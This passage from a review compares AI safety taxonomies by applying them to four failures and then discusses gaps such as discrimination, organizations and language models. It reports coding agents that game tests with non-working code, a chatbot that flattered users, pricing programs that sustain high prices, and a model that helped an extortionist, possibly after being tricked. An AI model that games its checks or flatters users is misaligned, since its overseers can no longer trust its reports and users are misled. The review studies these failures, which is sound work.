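| Accident sources, 2016: where did the design go wrong? | Several: reward hacking, scalable oversight | One at most: side effects | None | Several: reward hacking, scalable oversight |
| Clusters, 2018: which safety question does the case raise? | One: value specification | Several: value specification, societal consequences | One or two: societal consequences, and security if the user tricked the model | One: value specification |
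| Specification, robustness and assurance, 2017–2018: does R match R\*, and can people inspect and correct the system? | Several: specification, assurance | One or two: assurance, and specification if R\* counts customers | One or two: assurance, and robustness if the user tricked the model | Several: specification, assurance |
| Delegation grid, 2020: how many people delegate to how many systems? | One: single/single | One: multi/multi | One: single/single, but the delegation worked | Several: single/single, multi/single |
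| Hubinger's criteria, 2020: which test would the training plan fail? | Several: outer alignment, performance competitiveness | One at most: outer alignment | None | One: outer alignment |

### Two faulty rewards

The coding and flattery cases get similar placements because both systems did well on an incomplete measure. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests serve as the reward R, and the hidden tests approximate R\*, the score for what people want.

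*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that comes even closer to this definition. The researchers trained four language models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an evaluator with known loopholes. They used a stricter evaluator only to audit the results. If a model's programs pass the first evaluator on 90 percent of problems and the strict one on 60 percent, the model gets credit on 30 percent of problems for programs that don't work.

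A gap between scores on two sets of tests doesn't prove that an agent cheated, because an honest programmer can also write features that fail when combined. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) addresses this by planting loopholes in 89 coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Amodei and colleagues suggested such "trip wires" in 2016, but warned that a capable agent might recognize and avoid them.

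Both cases also involve scalable oversight. Coding agents can write more code than any developer can review, so the tests become the main check. In the flattery case, a thumbs-up is a shortcut for careful evaluation. *Concrete Problems* gives a similar example, in which designers reward a robot if its user seems happy on seeing the office, because nobody has time to study every result for hours.

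"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests that combining several rewards might make them harder to exploit. OpenAI already combined several, and believes the update weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. A combination of rewards protects against flattery only if the weights are right. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 5.8. If it has only half the weight, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6.5.

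Hubinger's criteria separate the two cases better. Both fail on outer alignment, because people would not like a system that really pursued those rewards. An agent whose long programs break in use also fails on performance competitiveness, but the flattering model did well with the small group of users who tried it before release.

These placements assume that a faulty reward caused the failure. If a coding agent had instead learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, the failure would count as a robustness problem under the 2017 rule and an inner alignment problem under Hubinger's.

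In the delegation grid, a failure's place depends on how people use the systems. A developer with one coding agent is a single/single case, but a team of agents makes it single/multi, and cheating might then spread from one agent to another. Each conversation with ChatGPT looks like single/single delegation, but choosing ChatGPT's default behavior is a multi/single problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

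### Whose wishes count?

The pricing case is harder to place because the sellers may be pleased with what the program does. The program has no specification problem if R\* is a seller's profit, since R\* then matches R, but it does have one if R\* also accounts for what customers pay. Whether the program is outer aligned likewise depends on who has to like the result.

The 2016 scheme doesn't clearly place this failure either. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a substitute for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction or decision. High prices resemble these because customers bear the cost of a decision that the sellers' programs make. But they also define an accident by what the designer intended, so high prices aren't an accident if the seller wanted the highest possible profit.

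Everitt and colleagues place side effects under value specification, giving the example of companies that pollute in pursuit of profit. Their cluster on societal consequences also covers economic effects.

The delegation grid fits best, because the high prices depend on how the programs respond to each other. Economists usually explain such prices by saying that each seller expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $18 that day, but both earn only $4 a day after that.

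Whether undercutting is more profitable depends on how heavily a program weights future profits. If it weights each day's profit at 90 percent of the previous day's, keeping the price high is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = $100, and undercutting is worth 18 + 0.9 × 4 / (1 − 0.9) = $54. At 50 percent, the figures are $20 and $22, so the program cuts its price. Replacing one 90 percent program with a 50 percent program can therefore end the high prices, even if the other program stays the same.

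*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. It notes that earlier studies usually assumed nearly identical agents in very simplified markets, which is a good reason not to assume that every pair of pricing programs will collude. However, *Learning to Charge More* cites some evidence from real markets, a 2024 study in which pricing software raised filling stations' margins only in markets with more than one station.

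Pricing also raises an assurance problem for regulators. *Learning to Charge More* concludes that testing whether sellers punish price cuts can miss some of the high prices that Q-learning produces. Even if regulators detect these prices, the sellers may have done nothing illegal, because the law on collusion generally requires an agreement.

### When the system does what its user wants

The criminal got useful work from Claude Code, so on the delegation grid this is successful single/single delegation. The victims aren't counted because they delegated nothing. Critch and Krueger cover malice in a separate list of risks, but that list is about human extinction rather than crimes like extortion.

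Neither Amodei and colleagues' list of accident sources nor Hubinger's four criteria covers the criminal's intention. A model could meet all four criteria and still help someone who hides the purpose of a request. Everitt and colleagues discuss misuse mainly in their policy section, so their closest cluster is societal consequences.

If the criminal tricked the model into ignoring its training, the case also belongs under security in the 2018 review and under robustness in DeepMind's scheme. Leike and colleagues included robustness to adversaries among their eight problems, but their adversary tries to reduce the agent's reward, while the criminal wants the agent to succeed.

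### Why a diagnosis and a response can both be right

Every case fits more than one of Sotala and Yampolskiy's three classes because people can usually respond to the same failure at different points. With the coding agent, developers could improve the reward, an internal constraint, or block the agent's access to the scoring program, an external constraint.

OpenAI's response to the flattery shows that a developer can stop a failure without correcting its diagnosed cause. If the rewards were the main cause, then "wrong objective" is the correct diagnosis under Amodei and colleagues' scheme. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. Neither step corrected the rewards, but restoring the earlier version removed the faulty model from use.

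OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. Some expert testers had felt that the April model was slightly off, but the company released it because users who tried it liked it. Giving such doubts more weight changes how the company decides on releases, so it fits best among the 2014 survey's societal responses, although the survey mostly covers governments and society at large.

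A response can make sense even when the system has no fault. In the pricing case, each program may be doing what its owner wants, leaving the owner nothing to repair. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes public rules for the market where the agents compete. Similarly, police can pursue an extortionist even if no one finds a mistake in the model's training.

### What translation loses

The 2016 accident sources distinguish a reward that is easy to exploit from a true objective that takes too much work to check. The 2018 clusters put both under value specification. The distinction matters to a software company, because it could fix a loophole in its tests in an afternoon but might need many more reviewers to judge a large program properly.

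Classifying failures by specification, robustness and assurance leaves out how many people and systems are involved. The pricing programs' high prices and the coding agent's faked test results can both count as specification failures, even though an engineer can study the coding agent alone but has to study the pricing programs together. The delegation grid records those numbers but not the cause of the failure, so it classes both the coding agent and the extortionist's tool as single/single, although the coding agent didn't do what its user wanted and the extortionist's tool did.

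Classifying a failure by the response to it reveals little about the original problem. For example, "internal constraint" could mean giving a coding agent a better reward or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Classifying the failure by diagnosis is more informative, but it still doesn't show which response would be quickest or cheapest.

Specification corresponds fairly well to outer alignment, as the coding and flattery cases show. Robustness corresponds less well to inner alignment, because an agent that walks into lava may still be pursuing the goal it was trained on.

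The other problem schemes have no equivalent of competitiveness. Translating Hubinger's account of the flattery case into "specification" leaves out that users liked the model, the main reason OpenAI released it.

People who record AI failures would therefore do better to record the facts than one scheme's label. They could note what the system was rewarded for, what each affected group wanted, how many people and systems were involved, and whether anyone intended harm. A later reader could work out most of the table's placements from those facts, but not the reverse.

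## What did most of the schemes leave out?

Most schemes from 2014 to 2020 have no obvious place for harms to people who never chose to use an AI system. Partly for that reason, most barely mention discrimination. Most also omit the methods of conventional safety engineering, the organizations that run AI systems, and interactions between AI systems, which Critch and Krueger took up. Most don't treat language models as a main subject. These omissions have different causes, and later researchers filled some of the gaps much faster than others.

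### Discrimination and other present-day harms

Researchers were already studying discrimination by software in 2016. Amodei and colleagues cited some of this work and strongly supported it, but set it aside to concentrate on accidents.

The agenda by Russell and colleagues is a partial exception. They warn that automation could widen income gaps and that the losses might fall unequally by race, class and gender, but they are discussing jobs and wages rather than software that treats applicants unfairly. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues found no other agenda broad enough to cover the legal, economic and political consequences of AGI.

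The technical categories can cover some cases of discrimination, such as Amazon's hiring tool, which counts as a specification failure. But someone first has to decide what fair treatment would be. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes two research habits. AI safety researchers tend to have a machine learn people's preferences from their behaviour, so the designers don't have to decide which values matter. Researchers in fair machine learning start from standards that institutions already use and try to express them mathematically. They then have to choose among them, because a system can't meet all the standards at once.

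Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. A bank with a perfect predictor would approve 60 and 30, making no mistakes but approving the two groups at different rates. To approve 45 from each group, it would have to turn down 15 people in the first group who would repay and accept 15 in the second who wouldn't. Better training can't settle which outcome is right, because somebody first has to choose what the Gridworlds paper calls R\*.

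### How separate are safety and ethics research?

Research on fairness, accountability and the immediate social effects of AI is usually called AI ethics. Some of its supporters argue that the focus on unlikely catastrophes in AI safety draws money and attention away from harms that are already happening. Some critics of AI ethics answer that engineers can't easily turn a demand for justice into a change to a model.

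In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. Only 9.5 percent of these matched both sets of keywords, and the rest were counted as pure safety or pure ethics.

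Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one group. But 51 percent of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, so the authors are less neatly divided than the 83.1 percent figure suggests.

They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. As a check, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and measured the network again.

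| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author within five co-authorship links | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Shuffling barely changes the first two figures, so a few prolific authors would connect this network whatever they studied. The third figure is better evidence of a division, because safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect than they would be by chance.

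The study leaves out journals and preprints, and co-authorship doesn't show who reads whose work. Its safety keywords also came from surveys built around the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, so its account of the division partly depends on that paper's idea of what safety is.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers discuss rather than who wrote them, using 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields. About 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

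Only 59 of the safety and ethics papers engaged closely with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. Many of these were about whose values an AI system should follow, and none was about robustness to attack, a common subject in the rest of the collection. Another 32 papers mainly attacked the other field, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

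The scores are somewhat uncertain. The researchers' scores for a sample of papers at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figure isn't a fully independent check.

### The methods of safety engineering

Safety engineers who work on products such as aircraft and medicines identify the ways a product could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes that reduce the total risk. Most of the schemes sort problems without requiring such estimates.

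Russell and colleagues came closest to conventional engineering. They pointed to seL4, an operating system core that its developers had checked mathematically against a precise description of what it should do. They also thought control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as robots, was highly relevant. But they warned that both approaches are harder to use when a system learns or works in surroundings its designers only partly know.

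*AI Safety for Everyone*, also by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, gives evidence that the wider field was closer to engineering than the schemes suggest. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, finished on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following references to and from 11 influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383.

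Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts. They found four clusters of terms and compared each with an older kind of safety work.

| Cluster | Typical concerns | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| People and society | Trust, accountability, health | Aviation and medical safety |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Keeping an agent within limits while it learns | Control theory and systems engineering |
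| Supervised learning | Accuracy despite noisy or unusual data | Reliability engineering |
| Attacks and defences | Inputs designed to fool a model | Cybersecurity |

Problems with noisy and unusual data formed the largest of eight groups of risks. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction, and included a few papers on existential risk.

This is good evidence that published safety research covers much more than existential risk, but weaker evidence that researchers use engineering methods. Any search for "robust" will find work on noisy data, and a paper about mislabelled photographs can share the aims of reliability engineering without estimating any hazards. The review also found relatively little real-world testing of robots and other physical systems, although such testing is routine in aviation.

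The review also leaves out forum discussions and most preprints, and its search ended before much of the recent work on language models.

### The organizations and people around a system

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems from the 2016 agenda with real failures. They found that the agenda's terms described part of each case but left out what the people and companies involved had done.

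For safe exploration, their example was companies that use public roads to collect data for self-driving cars. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a truck in Florida, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Journalists focused on the software. Tesla's system had not distinguished the truck's white side from the sky, and Uber's had not identified a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

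The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States, also found that Uber's test driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review drivers' behavior but rarely did, and the board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, the driver could have taken over but had come to rely too much on Autopilot, and the car's use of the steering wheel to check the driver's attention didn't work well.

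Both cars had a way for a person to step in, as the technical schemes recommend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's software misses 100 pedestrians in every million crossings. An attentive driver who catches 99 percent of these misses leaves one collision. If the driver spends half the time looking at a phone, about 50 collisions remain, even though the software is the same.

As an example of a side effect, Raji and Dobbe discuss a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private records. *Concrete Problems* treats a side effect as something the designer overlooked. Raji and Dobbe object that a company may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. They also include harms from building a system, such as poor pay for the workers who label disturbing images.

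Their example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after regulators approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, but only four of those patients had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's advice. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

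Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as in designing them, test their categories against real cases, and consult the people a system affects.

The cases were chosen to fit the three problems, so they can't show how often organizations are at fault. Better software might also have prevented both crashes. But the crashes are strong evidence that a diagnosis can be technically correct and still miss the cheapest remedy. At Uber, that remedy may have been for managers to check on their drivers.

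Some schemes did cover organizations. Russell and colleagues had asked for research on how cars should hand control back to people, the problem in the Tesla crash. Sotala and Yampolskiy included laws and institutions, and Critch and Krueger covered committees that share control of a system and races between developers. Both of these last two works mostly concerned AI far more powerful than the AI in a test car.

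The criticism has continued in Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which responds to the *International AI Safety Report* from the viewpoint of system safety. This field treats accidents as failures of a whole arrangement of machines, people and rules.

### Language models

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, pointed out that earlier work on alignment mostly imagined machines that act in the physical world for someone. Its four examples were *Concrete Problems*; the Gridworlds paper; Ortega and Maini's post on specification, robustness and assurance; and the 2018 literature review, whose lead author was Tom Everitt.

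Amodei and colleagues had made this choice because they thought that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential to cause harm, while a machine that controls an industrial process could do damage before anyone corrected it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this view is "perhaps" why language systems received so little attention. They disagree with the view because a system that produces only text can still deceive or manipulate people, and because companies can often release software faster than physical products.

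They also noted that someone could connect a language system's output to machinery. People have since given language models tools that let them act, and a criminal used one such system, Claude Code, to steal data. The flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged impulsive actions through conversation alone. Whether a system advised or acted was therefore a poor guide to whether it would need attention.

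There were two partial exceptions. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed oracle AI, although earlier work on oracles assumed a machine at least as intelligent as a person. Hubinger expected that imitating human language would be a competitive way to train systems to reason and make decisions.

Leaving out language models is easier to excuse than the other omissions. GPT-3, whose performance prompted much of the interest in these models, appeared in 2020, after most of the schemes. The omission also did less lasting damage, because researchers could apply the old categories to the new systems. Çağatan and Zhao, for example, ran the 2017 grids as text. Most of the newer research topics in Arb Research's 2025 list concern the behaviour of language models.

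Kenton and colleagues' *Alignment of Language Agents* concentrates on mistakes by a system's designers and sets aside malicious use, job losses and worse performance for speakers of some dialects.

### How much should "AI safety" cover?

Every scheme needs a limit, but the label on it can affect which research gets money and which experts governments consult. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini compare three ways to define the field:

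- **The Safety Conception** includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- **The Catastrophic Conception** includes only or mainly research on catastrophes caused by future systems.
- **The Engineering Conception** includes research that uses the methods of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what typical AI safety research has in common and whether adopting it would reduce harm.

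"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" argues that the Catastrophic Conception fails to explain the field because much of the field's research, such as work on interpretability, applies equally to present systems. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both reflect the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception would exclude proposals for regulation and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power.

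They argue that the two narrower definitions would lead people to automatically dismiss some projects that could reduce harm. To the objection that a broad definition would take resources from preventing catastrophes, they answer that this work would still come first if it were shown to prevent the most harm. They want the same conferences to accept both kinds of research and companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams.

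Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case that the two kinds of research belong together. Their argument about reducing harm is less convincing because they assume a broad field would set priorities by merit. Funders can't easily compare a small chance of catastrophe with discrimination that is happening now. A specialized group might do better work on either problem, even if the definition of its field is arbitrary.

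Critch and Krueger defend a narrower scope without claiming that what they left out is unimportant. They warn that a method may work on today's systems but fail on more powerful ones, giving people false confidence. That is a good reason to study severe risks separately. But they regard the overlap with present-day safety and ethics as an advantage, because it lets researchers work on concrete examples and collaborate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that separate communities can follow independent lines of research without agreeing on a compromise.

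This defence works fairly well for discrimination, which requires its own legal and statistical knowledge. Other researchers were studying it, and Amodei and colleagues told readers that it mattered. The defence works less well for organizations. Uber's managers were part of the arrangement that was supposed to keep the car safe, so a list of accident sources is incomplete without them.

There is only limited evidence that the omissions shaped later research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no safety papers in which researchers consulted affected people about a system's design, and much less work on labour conditions and the environment in safety than in ethics. But Dean and colleagues trace fair machine learning to separate origins, including data-mining research and a news investigation into racial bias in pretrial detention software, so the fields might have grown apart even without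 these schemes.

The schemes more clearly influenced how people later measured the field. *Mind the Gap!* took some of its keywords from *Concrete Problems*. *AI Safety for Everyone* followed references from 11 papers, including *Concrete Problems*, and based its eight groups of risks on DeepMind's categories.

None of these studies tracks funding, but the omissions could have affected it through Riedel and Deibel's database for donors, which was limited to work motivated by transformative AI. A donor who relied on it would have seen little research on fairness. Nobody has measured how much money donors gave based on such lists.
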